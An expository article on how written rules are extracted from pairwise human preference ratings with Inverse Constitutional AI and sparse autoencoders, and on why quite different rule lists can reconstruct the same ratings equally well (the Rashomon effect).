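# Choosing among equally predictive natural-language explanations of human ratings

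## How written rules are extracted from human ratings, and when two of them tie

A pairwise rating records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers of AI systems collect such ratings in large numbers, and researchers use language models to summarise them as short lists of written rules, such as "prefer the more detailed answer". Analysts usually judge how well a list explains the ratings by applying its rules to ratings that were not used to write them and counting how many the rules predict correctly. Quite different lists can score equally well on this test, so a high score does not show which rules, if any, the raters followed. Statisticians call the general problem the Rashomon effect.

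### What ratings are for, and what they leave out

Pairwise ratings are mainly used to train language models and to rank them. Training on these ratings most often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer fits a reward model (a network that scores responses) to the ratings and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by their visitors' votes.

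Raters' biases can pass into the models and leaderboards built on their ratings. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that raters sometimes favour assertive or grammatical responses over truthful ones. A model trained on such ratings may acquire the same bias, and a leaderboard built on them will favour models that have it. The ratings themselves do not show this bias because, as *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out, each one records a choice but not the rationale behind it. Reading thousands of long response pairs by hand is rarely feasible, and a reward model can predict the choices without explaining them.

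A developer can read, dispute and edit a written rule. For example, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that in Arena ratings, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and that many of the refused requests were toxic. A developer who knows this before training can relabel the affected pairs.

### Generating rules and testing them

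Inverse Constitutional AI takes its name from Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model judges responses by it. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for the list. Findeis and colleagues state it as an optimisation:

maximise over c: agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here c is a rule list, p₀ stands for the original ratings, and p_M(c) stands for the choices that a language model M makes on the same pairs with c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The limit of n rules keeps the list short enough to read; in most experiments n was five. Searching every list of English sentences is infeasible, so the algorithm approximates the optimum in five steps.

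1. **Generation.** A language model receives one pair of responses with its rating and proposes rules that would account for the choice, such as "select the more polite output". By default the algorithm uses two different prompts per pair and asks for several rules each time.
2. **Clustering.** Many of these proposals are near-duplicates. An embedding model turns each rule into a vector of numbers, placing sentences of similar meaning close together, and k-means clustering sorts the vectors into k groups.
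3. **Sampling.** The algorithm draws one rule at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. **Testing.** A language model applies each surviving rule to each pair and returns a vote: first response, second response, or not relevant. The algorithm compares the votes with the ratings and counts the correct, incorrect and irrelevant ones for every rule.
5. **Filtering.** Rules that do not help to recover the ratings go, as do rules relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs (the default threshold). The algorithm ranks the remainder by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

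The last step ranks rules by weighing accuracy against coverage, which is the share of pairs to which a rule applies. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 rated pairs, a rule favouring numbered lists applied to 12.2% of pairs and matched the rating on 73.4% of those, or about 58 correct votes and 21 incorrect ones, for a net score of 37. A rule favouring overly lengthy responses applied to 80.4% of pairs but was right on only 52.2% of those, so it ranks lower, with a net score of about 23.

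To check a finished list, the researchers put it in a language model's prompt and have the model choose between responses it has not seen. With 65 AlpacaEval pairs to build the list and 65 to test it, GPT-4o matched 68.5% of ratings when it had the list, and 72.6% when it had no list and simply chose the better response. The model already shared most of the raters' preferences, so a good score on these data is weak evidence that the rules helped. Findeis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with every rating reversed. GPT-4o then matched 26.9% of ratings without a list and 66.4% with a list built from the reversed ratings, so the rules clearly gave the model information it would not otherwise have used. Agreement on the reversed ratings fell to 40.8% when the researchers chose rules at random instead of testing and filtering them.

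The random draw in the third step can hide ties. If "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the more detailed response" land in the same cluster, the draw discards one of them before it is tested against the ratings, and the final list doesn't show that it was ever a candidate. Using more clusters makes this less likely but leaves more near-duplicates to test.

Clifford and colleagues separate three roles in a procedure like this one. The discoverer is the model that proposes rules. The annotator is the model that applies each rule to each pair. The executor is whatever turns the rules or their votes into a single prediction, which may be a language model with the whole list in its prompt or something as simple as a majority vote. One language model can fill all three roles, but they remain different jobs, and a rule list has no predictive accuracy until someone has specified an annotator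 or an executor for it. The measure that results is reconstruction accuracy, the share of held-out ratings that the list and its executor predict correctly:

accuracy = (1/N) × (number of pairs where the predicted choice equals the rater's choice)

where N is the number of held-out pairs. Guessing gives 50%. Across three datasets and six language models, Clifford and colleagues obtained an average of 64.5% for Inverse Constitutional AI with a prompted model as executor. About a third of ratings, in other words, go against the list.

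More recent methods also propose rules from rated pairs and then prune them. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a language model proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the other one, and a later step merges similar criteria into a bank shared across prompts. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model judges each pair again using only the criteria written for it, and the researchers keep the criteria if the model arrives at the original rating. This kind of filter can't choose between two sets of criteria that both lead the model to the original rating.

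### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

Movva and colleagues reverse the order of work. They first use a numerical procedure to find how paired responses tend to differ, then use a language model to put those differences into words.

The method subtracts the embedding of one response from the embedding of the other, which gives a vector that represents how responses A and B differ. A reader can't interpret any of this vector's 1,536 numbers, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code, and a sparse one may use only a few entries of the code at a time. Here the code has 32 entries, called features, of which about four are non-zero for a typical pair. This limit pushes the network towards features that each represent one recurring kind of difference.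 A positive value means that response A has more of the attribute, a negative value means that B has more, and zero means that the attribute does not distinguish them. The method has not used the ratings up to this point, so the features describe what a dataset *could* reveal about raters. If both responses in every pair were equally polite, no analysis could recover a preference for politeness.

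Next, a language model reads five pairs on which a feature has a large value and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each pair fits it better. The researchers then compute the correlation between these marks and the feature's values, and discard the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remain.

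Only then do the ratings enter, through a logistic regression for each feature j:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βⱼ·zⱼ + γ·x)

The outcome y is 1 if the rater preferred response A and 0 otherwise. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number into a probability, α is a constant, zⱼ is the value of the feature, and x is a control, here the difference in word count between the two responses. The researchers rescale zⱼ and x to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The coefficient βⱼ then measures the strength of the preference. With length held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that the rater chose A by e to the power βⱼ. If the coefficient is large and positive, the feature's description can be read as a rule. On Arena, for instance, headings, lists and bold type raise a response's win rate by 19 points.

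The researchers measured how well the features together predict ratings by fitting a regression on the whole code and reporting the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model assigns a higher score to a randomly drawn pair in which the rater chose A than to one in which the rater chose B. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ordering is 1. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned on the same ratings, which did not have to be human-readable, reached 0.766. The readable features captured an average of 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, ranging from 93% on Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the features miss most of what is predictable about the ratings. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics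 and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

The two methods do not recover the same rules. Movva and colleagues ran both on five datasets and, for each dataset, entered the top ten rules from each method into one regression. Of the 50 rules from their own method, 34 remained significant predictors, as did 21 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The comparison, run by the newer method's inventors, favours that method. It also means that each method missed something the other found in the same ratings. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as creativity and clarity, while the autoencoder produced narrower ones, such as a dislike of luxury recommendations.

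### A tie between length and detail

Two rules can tie even if they sometimes pick different responses. Suppose the candidate rules "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the more detailed response" both apply to every pair in a set of 100 rated pairs. Because detailed answers are usually long, the rules pick the same response in 90 pairs, and the raters chose that response in 60 of them. In the other 10 pairs, one response is longer and the other is more detailed. The raters chose the longer response in five and the more detailed response in five, so each rule matches 65 of the 100 ratings.

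| | Pairs | "Longer" matches the rating | "More detailed" matches the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules pick the same response | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Rules pick different responses | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All pairs | 100 | 65 | 65 |

Each rule has a reconstruction accuracy of 65%, close to the average that Clifford and colleagues measured. They also report full rule lists that tie in this way on real ratings. Only the 10 pairs on which the rules disagree can provide evidence for one over the other, and that evidence is evenly balanced. On the other 90 pairs, the rules make the same predictions, so they get the same number right.

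Combining the two rules by majority vote does not improve accuracy. The rules agree on 90 pairs and are right on 60 of them. They disagree on the other 10, where tossing a coin would get five right on average, so the expected score is again 65. An analyst could therefore report length alone, detail alone or both, with the same accuracy.

An attribute's coefficient in a regression depends on which other attributes are included. If each attribute is coded as +1 when response A has more of it and −1 when B does, and the regression has no constant, detail alone gets a coefficient of ln(65/35), or about 0.62. When length is added, the 90 pairs in which the longer response is also the more detailed one fix the sum of the two coefficients at ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69. The 10 pairs in which it is the less detailed one fix their difference at ln(5/5) = 0, so each coefficient is about 0.35. Controlling for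 length therefore reduces the apparent importance of detail by almost half. Movva and colleagues control for length in all their regressions but describe the choice as optional; without the control, features resembling length emerge among the preferences.

### The Rashomon set

The name for this situation comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four people testify about a violent incident, reporting the same facts but telling very different stories. According to the survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), scholars of memory, ethnography and communication used the idea in their own ways. The statistician Leo Breiman brought it into the study of predictive models.

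In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) coined the term "Rashomon Effect" for cases where many different models have about the same minimum error. His simplest example is a linear regression that uses five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Together they use 14 different variables, and only one appears in more than one equation. A reader would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. Breiman also found the effect in decision trees and neural networks. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error, and training one small neural network 100 times from different random starting points led to 32 distinct solutions of about equal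 accuracy.

A formal definition has to say which models are under consideration and how close counts as equally good. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, supply both. They fix in advance a class of models F, a loss function L that measures the error of a model f on a data point Z, and a reference model f₀ to serve as the benchmark. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

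R(ε) = { f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f₀, Z)] + ε }

where E denotes the average over the whole population from which the data come. In words, the set contains every model in the class whose expected error exceeds the benchmark's by at most ε. An analyst never sees the whole population, so Fisher and colleagues also define an empirical Rashomon set, which replaces the expected error with the average error in the sample.

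For ratings, a model is a rule list together with its annotator and executor. The loss is 1 when the prediction differs from the rating and 0 when it matches, so average loss is 1 minus accuracy. Both rules in the example have an average loss of 0.35. If "prefer the longer response" is the reference, "prefer the more detailed response" belongs to the empirical set even at ε = 0. A third rule with 62% accuracy would be outside the set at ε = 0 and enter once ε reached 0.03. The 100 pairs do not establish whether the length and detail rules would also tie over all the ratings that such raters might give, which is a question about the population set.

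The Rashomon set depends as much on the class F as on the tolerance. If the discoverer never generates a rule about detail, or the sampling step discards it, the set will omit that rule and the tie will go unnoticed. A Rashomon set may therefore be small because the search was narrow.

Ganesh and colleagues define Rashomon sets more generally: two models belong to the same set if they differ by no more than a stated threshold on every performance measure the analyst has chosen. An analyst could then require similar coverage as well as similar accuracy. But because the definition compares models two at a time, it can be unclear which models belong to the set. With a threshold of 2 points, a list at 65% accuracy ties with one at 63%, which ties with one at 61%, but the lists at 65% and 61% do not tie. Comparing every model with the same reference model avoids this problem.

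### What an explanation may claim

Breiman distinguished two goals in analysing data: predicting future outcomes and learning how nature connects inputs to outcomes. A model can achieve the first without achieving the second. As Rudin (2025) restates in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, when many models are equally good, an analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data. Ratings come from people, who may respond to an attribute without noticing it. A rule list can therefore be read as three different claims: that it predicts the ratings, that it describes what influenced them, or that it describes what the rater noticed.

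The predictive claim is that the list, applied by a stated procedure, matches a certain share of held-out ratings. Anyone with the ratings and the procedure can check this. In the length-and-detail example, the claim is true of both rules.

A causal claim is stronger than a predictive one because it requires that the attribute named in the rule changes what raters choose. For length, this means that raters would choose a response more (or less) often if it were longer but otherwise the same. "Prefer the longer response" can predict well even if length has no such effect, because raters may be responding to detail, which tends to add length. Or they may prefer complete answers, which are usually both longer and more detailed.

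A feature can predict real ratings without causing them. In Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings on value-laden and everyday questions, Movva and colleagues found that an emphasis on environmental sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop in a response's win rate. When they looked at the pairs, the topic was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Raters were probably penalizing irrelevance, and sustainability was its most frequent form in these data. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A rule against mentioning sustainability would predict these ratings well but give bad results on prompts where the subject matters. The researchers make no causal claim for their features, and they add that a model trained on the ratings can learn a feature whether or not it is causal.

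To say that raters consciously used a rule is to say that they had it in mind and applied it. This claim neither implies nor follows from the claim that the rule caused their ratings. Length may sway a rater who would sincerely deny caring about it. Another rater may deliberately reward correct citations, but if few responses contain any, the rule will apply to too few pairs to pass a filter like the one in Inverse Constitutional AI. Findeis and colleagues say that their lists cannot establish what raters had in mind.

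Some of the raters in Community Alignment also wrote down why they preferred a response, which provides some evidence on whether raters use the features consciously. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features most active on the same pair. The explanation matched at least one of the four in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for four features drawn at random from the inactive ones. The gap is too large to be chance, so the features have some connection with the reasons that raters give. But the test is lenient, since random features match a third of the time, and people are often poor at reporting what moved them. A rater who writes "it was more detailed" is reporting what they believe their reason was, and may still have chosen the response for its length.

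## Rule lists that differ in content but reconstruct ratings equally well

### Two explanations of the PRISM ratings

PRISM is a dataset of rated conversations, many on controversial or value-laden topics, between 1,396 people and 21 language models. Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on 800 PRISM ratings with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat as discoverer, annotator and executor, then repeated the run with GPT-4o-mini in all three roles. Each run produced a list of 30 rules. On 400 held-out ratings, reconstruction accuracy was 65.7% for the DeepSeek list and 66.0% for the GPT-4o-mini list, a difference of about one rating.

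The two lists share little content. Every rule begins with "Select the response that", and the first ten in each list include these:

| Found by DeepSeek v3.1 | Found by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| "expresses understanding of the user's concern" | "invites further elaboration on topics" |
| "focuses on interpersonal relationships context" | "includes practical cashflow management advice" |
| "fully embodies the character's traits" | "suggests regular maintenance for longevity" |
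| "provides more detailed meal descriptions" | "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures" |

Clifford and colleagues describe the first list as mainly about interpersonal and narrative qualities, and the second as mainly about managing the conversation and giving practical advice. An analyst who had only the first list might report that raters want empathy. A typical rule in either list is also irrelevant to most ratings, since half of the DeepSeek rules applied to at most 2.3% of the training pairs, and half of the GPT-4o-mini rules to at most 6.7%.

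The researchers chose this pair of lists because their scores matched, so the pair proves that ties exist but not that they are common. The scores of all six models on PRISM give a rough idea of how often ties occur. In the table, a "judge" is a language model that reads the whole list and picks a response, and "majority vote" counts the votes of the individual rules.

| Model in all roles | Accuracy with judge | Accuracy with majority vote |
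|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 Chat | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.3% | 64.7% |

In six of the 15 possible pairs of lists, the two lists score within one percentage point of each other with a judge. Five pairs are that close with majority vote, and only two are that close under both methods. Near-equal scores are therefore common in these data. It is unknown how often lists with near-equal scores really differ in content, because Clifford and colleagues compared the wording of only one pair, by reading the lists rather than measuring their overlap.

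That pair ties only when a judge applies the lists. Under majority vote, the DeepSeek list leads by 4.4 points, or about 18 of the 400 ratings. The judges may have made up for weak rules with their own preferences. GPT-4o matched most AlpacaEval ratings with no list at all, so two judges could score alike because they have similar preferences, whatever their lists contain. The PRISM comparison doesn't include a judge without a list, so it is unclear how much of the 66% the rules contributed.

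### Two selections from one pool of rules

The PRISM runs used a different model in every role, so any of the three roles could be responsible for the difference in content. Clifford and colleagues also made a more controlled comparison, selecting 30 rules from the same pool in two ways. The first used Inverse Constitutional AI's built-in ranking, which scores each rule by correct votes minus incorrect votes. The second used a greedy procedure that starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the rule that most improves a majority vote on the training ratings. The ranking tends to select near-duplicates, since a paraphrase of a high-scoring rule usually scores well too. The greedy procedure tends to add rules that correct the existing list's mistakes, since a paraphrase adds little to a majority vote.

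Averaged over the models and datasets, the greedy lists scored 70.5% on the training ratings and the ranked lists 66.8%, as expected, since the greedy procedure maximises this score. On held-out ratings, the greedy lists scored 61.5% and the ranked lists 62.7%, a gap smaller than the uncertainty of about two points on each figure. (The main results table gives 60.7% for the greedy lists, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) With a judge as executor, the greedy lists scored 64.5% and the ranked lists 64.1%.

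The two lists differed more in content than in score. In an example from AlpacaEval, they share only three of their first ten rules, which favour professional language, examples of benefits and a conclusive ending. Most of the other rules in the ranked list are about thoroughness and clarity, such as "provides detailed justification". The others in the greedy list include more specific rules about hashtags, character development, mood-setting and code examples. The discoverer had already written every rule in both lists, so the difference comes entirely from how the analyst chose among them.

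### One list, several sets of predictions

A list of rules does not specify what to do when the rules conflict. Suppose two rules favour response A and a third, which was more accurate on the training ratings, favours response B. A majority vote picks A, while a "priority vote", which follows the most accurate rule that applies, picks B. Both are reasonable ways to apply the list.

Clifford and colleagues tested five executors on the same lists, using AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with each of the six models. Three were the judge, the majority vote and the priority vote, and the other two were models fitted to the rules' votes. A decision tree checks one rule's vote at a time until it reaches a prediction, while a set of boosted trees adds together the outputs of many small trees. The table shows results on held-out ratings, averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset and model. "Refined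 rules" come from a procedure called ICAI+, described below.

| Executor | Accuracy, original rules | Accuracy, refined rules | Agreement with judge, original rules | Agreement with judge, refined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
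| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original rules, the judge and the majority vote agree on 73.4% of pairs. On the other 26.6%, exactly one of these two executors is right, because there are only two responses to choose from. The judge is 3.8 points more accurate overall, so it alone is right on 15.2% of pairs and the majority vote alone on 11.4%. Both are right on 49.3%, so on just over half of the pairs at least one executor predicts the rating incorrectly from the list.

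The refined rules show even more clearly that a single list can yield two different predictors with nearly the same score. With these rules, the judge and the majority vote are within a point of each other in accuracy but disagree on 21.6% of pairs.

The choice of executor can also affect which rules seem important. A small decision tree can follow a priority vote easily but cannot reproduce a majority vote among many rules, as Clifford and colleagues prove. Take an odd number d of rules, each of which always votes for A or B. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, where the tree makes its prediction. A leaf can safely predict A only if the path to it has found at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A; otherwise all the remaining votes might go to B. At most (d − 1)/2 votes are then still open, so the leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations of votes. Response A wins in half of the 2^d possible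 combinations, so the number of leaves that predict A is at least

2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

A decision tree needs at least 16,384 leaves to reproduce a majority vote over 29 rules, but only 59 to reproduce a priority vote over the same rules, even if rules may abstain. Analysts keep trees small to make them readable and to avoid fitting noise, and small trees tend to rely on a few dominant rules. In these experiments, the trees matched the priority vote on 83.6% of pairs and the majority vote on 74.7%. A reader could conclude from such a tree that raters care mainly about a few things, when the limit on the tree's size had ruled out any more balanced account.

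Changing the judge can matter even more. GPT-4o could follow the lists that Findeis and colleagues built from reversed AlpacaEval ratings, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. Anthropic's Claude models lost less accuracy when applying the best of these lists.

### One rule, several readings

Majority votes and trees have explicit procedures for combining votes, but they still depend on an annotator to produce the votes. Clifford and colleagues sampled ten original rules from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply the resulting 60 rules to the same response pairs. Two models agreed on whether a rule applied in 82.8% of cases on average. When both said that it applied, they agreed on which response it favoured in 72.2% of cases. One model run twice on the same rules agreed with itself 87.0% of the time on whether a rule applied and 80.5% of the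 time on its direction. (In their introduction, Clifford and colleagues give 73.0% for agreement between models on the original rules, but in their tables that figure belongs to the refined ones.)

Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how models interpret a rule, but the larger part may be noise. Different models disagree on direction in 27.8% of cases, while two runs of the same model disagree in 19.5%, so changing the model adds about eight percentage points. The noise is surprising because the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Their prompt may have contributed by telling annotators to be decisive and to abstain only if a rule truly could not apply, which pushes them to choose a direction in close cases.

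The weakest annotator, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average. It agreed with the other five models in only about 66% of cases, while those five agreed with one another in about 75%. More capable annotators may agree more often, though the best pair in the study, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o, reached only 79.9%.

If two annotators apply the rule "provides more detailed subtopics" differently, its coverage and accuracy depend on the annotator as well as the rule. Two lists that tie with one annotator may therefore not tie with another. For this reason, Clifford and colleagues recommend that analysts report the discoverer, annotator and executor along with the rules.

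### What refinement fixes

Some of the disagreement between executors is due to badly written rules. ICAI+, the refinement procedure that Clifford and colleagues propose, changes how the discoverer arrives at its rules:

1. The discoverer proposes rules from individual pairs, as before.
2. The annotator applies each rule to a sample of up to 100 training pairs. The procedure drops a rule early if it applies to too few pairs (the cutoff is 2% or 4%) or if its accuracy is too low (below 55% in most runs).
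3. If a rule's accuracy is mediocre, usually between 55% and 65%, the discoverer sees examples on which it succeeded and failed and writes a more precise version, which goes back to be tested.
4. The process continues until 50 rules have passed.

The rewritten rules often contain exceptions. One favours metaphors "only when they creatively clarify or simplify complex concepts". In a separate test with ten-rule majority votes, rewritten rules predicted ratings better than rules that had only passed the filter, so filtering alone does not explain the gain.

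Refinement greatly increased the rules' coverage but improved the judge's accuracy only slightly. For GPT-4o-mini on PRISM, the average rule applied to 15.5% of training pairs before refinement and 67.0% after it. Accuracy on held-out ratings rose from 66.0% to 66.5% for the judge and from 60.8% to 68.8% for the majority vote. Averaged over all 18 combinations, the judge gained one point and the majority vote about four. A majority vote uses only the rules, whereas a judge can also interpret vague rules and supply missing criteria. Clifford and colleagues point out that part of a judge's accuracy therefore comes from the judge and should not count as evidence for the list. Their result also shows that an analyst can use a transparent executor with little loss of accuracy if the rules are good enough.

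Refining the rules did little to increase agreement between annotator models. Different models agreed on a rule's direction in 72.2% of cases before refinement and 73.0% after, a change well within the margin of error. Agreement on whether a rule applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, largely because of GPT-5.4-nano. A rule with an exception requires the annotator to judge whether the exception holds, which gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake.

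Refinement doesn't make one list consistently better either. For PRISM, the refined DeepSeek list scored higher than the refined GPT-4o-mini list with a judge (68.2% vs. 66.5%) but lower with a majority vote (68.0% vs. 68.8%).

### Changing the prompt, the sample and the clustering

Other studies have varied the extraction procedure. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, noticed that Inverse Constitutional AI often produces rules tied to the pair that prompted them, such as one about a user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Their first variant prompts the discoverer for more general rules and keeps the rule closest to the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. Their second uses embeddings of content, style and sentiment to group the response pairs before any rules are generated, then gives the discoverer three similar pairs at a time.

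On 500 held-out ratings of harmlessness, the original procedure scored 60.65% and the two variants 60.55% and 60.75%. Henneking and Beger also tested a list of irrelevant rules, including a rule to prefer cats to dogs, and it scored 56.60%. The real lists scored only about four points higher, which left little room for the variants to differ. The procedures differed more on ratings selected for a clear difference in quality, where the original scored 71.2% and the variants 73.8% and 76.2%.

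Henneking and Beger also built a synthetic dataset by having GPT-4o rewrite responses to follow one of five known rules, and they treated the rewritten response as the preferred one. On 50 held-out pairs, the original procedure and the two variants reached 92%, 94% and 93% accuracy. A language model then compared each extracted list with the five true rules and scored their similarity at 5.0, 5.0 and 5.4 out of 10. The list that predicted best was therefore not the one rated most similar to the true rules. This is weak evidence, because the accuracies differ by one pair at most and the model gave the true rules only 5.8 when it compared them with themselves.

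Random variation in the procedure can also change the rules. Findeis and colleagues repeated their AlpacaEval experiment with six random seeds and a different sample of ratings for each. Only some of the resulting lists included rules favouring verbose or redundant responses, so an analyst who ran the procedure once might or might not have reported a bias towards length.

Grouping similar response pairs before writing rules does not guarantee more general rules. Kostolansky (2024), in a thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, clustered the embeddings of response pairs and had a language model write a rule for each cluster. The clusters reflected conversation topics rather than preferences, and Kostolansky concluded that the approach failed to recover a usable list.

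### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Autoencoders can also have this problem, even though no language model is involved until the features have been learned. Their training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features.

Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF with different seeds and matched each feature in one with the most similarly described feature in the other. They report that a randomly chosen feature generally has a close counterpart, and they print five examples. In one, "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice" is paired with "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information". They do not report how often features have close counterparts overall. The method pairs every feature with its nearest match, even if that match is poor.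 When they changed the embedding model instead of the seed, one of the five printed pairs matched a feature about withholding instructions for harmful or rude actions with one about brief, unspecific responses.

Researchers have measured stability more thoroughly in autoencoders that decompose the internal activations of language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The shared fraction was 42% for an autoencoder with about 32,000 features and 30% for one with 131,000 features trained on a larger language model. With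 nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a plausible description does not show that another run would find the same feature.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the two studies used different language models and autoencoder sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required a match in only one half of the autoencoder. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8%, where it levelled off.

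Removing unstable features harmed the autoencoder's reconstructions far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for how rarely they were active. The unstable features were not pure noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, even though the individual features changed.

Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that u is the direction in which responses become longer and v the direction in which they become more detailed. Any difference between two responses that combines them can be written in two ways:

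a·u + b·v = ((a + b)/2)·(u + v) + ((a − b)/2)·(u − v)

One run could produce a feature for length and another for detail. A second run could produce a feature for "longer and more detailed" and another for "longer but less detailed". Both sets of features describe the response pairs equally well, but they lead to different rules. If length and detail usually rise together by similar amounts, the second set needs fewer active features. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed in artificial data that this ambiguity can make features unstable. When they placed 20 true features in a plane, the autoencoders recovered the plane, but individual features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

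The autoencoders for ratings may be more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds increases as the number of features falls, and both studies found that it increases when fewer features are active at once. Movva and colleagues use 32 features, about four of them active, far fewer than in either study. But the trend has not been tested at numbers that small, and runs are most likely to differ in how they divide correlated attributes, such as length and detail.

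## Why ratings leave the explanation open, and how much data would settle it

Different explanations can predict the same ratings equally well for four main reasons. Raters disagree, which limits how accurate any explanation can be. Attributes such as length, detail and formatting tend to occur together, so rules about them make similar predictions. Most test sets are too small to reveal modest differences in accuracy. Finally, there are many ways to word nearly the same rule. Collecting more ratings breaks only some of these ties.

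### Disagreement between raters

When two people choose different responses from the same pair, a rule list can match only one of them. How often this happens depends on the task. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters judged pairs of responses, and two raters agreed on 57.6% of pairs on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, two raters agreed 56.0% of the time.

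Agreement is higher for general chat. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), visitors' votes matched experts' choices on 72% to 83% of pairs, and two experts matched each other on 79.4% of pairs in one comparison and 89.8% in another. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, reports 72% agreement between users and experts and 77% between experts when ties are excluded, and 56% and 59% when they are included.

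Agreement between raters puts a ceiling on reconstruction accuracy. Suppose that a share p of raters, at least half, prefers the more popular response in a pair. An explanation that takes no account of who is rating does best by predicting the popular response, and it is then right with probability p. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability

g = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is the same for every pair, the ceiling is (1 + √(2g − 1))/2. If p varies between pairs, the ceiling is lower, but never below g. Agreement of 57.6% therefore implies a ceiling between 57.6% and 69.5%, and agreement of 77% implies one between 77% and 87%. For the persuasion judgements the range is 56% to 67%, and on average 65.2% of a pair's raters were in the majority. Clifford and colleagues' average of 64.5% would be close to the ceiling for ratings as divided as the persuasion judgements, but well below it for ratings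 as consistent as the Arena experts'.

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their previous answers. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistent ratings on related prompts as a possible sign that raters have no settled attitude or form one on the spot. In such cases there may be no stable rule to recover.

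Other disagreements reflect lasting differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found that people often differed over verbosity, format and refusals. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found the widest differences over paragraphs and bulleted lists. Paragraphs lower a response's win rate by 48 points overall, yet an estimated 18% of raters prefer them, so the rule "prefer bulleted lists" fits the pooled ratings but is wrong for those raters.

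### How noise enlarges the Rashomon set

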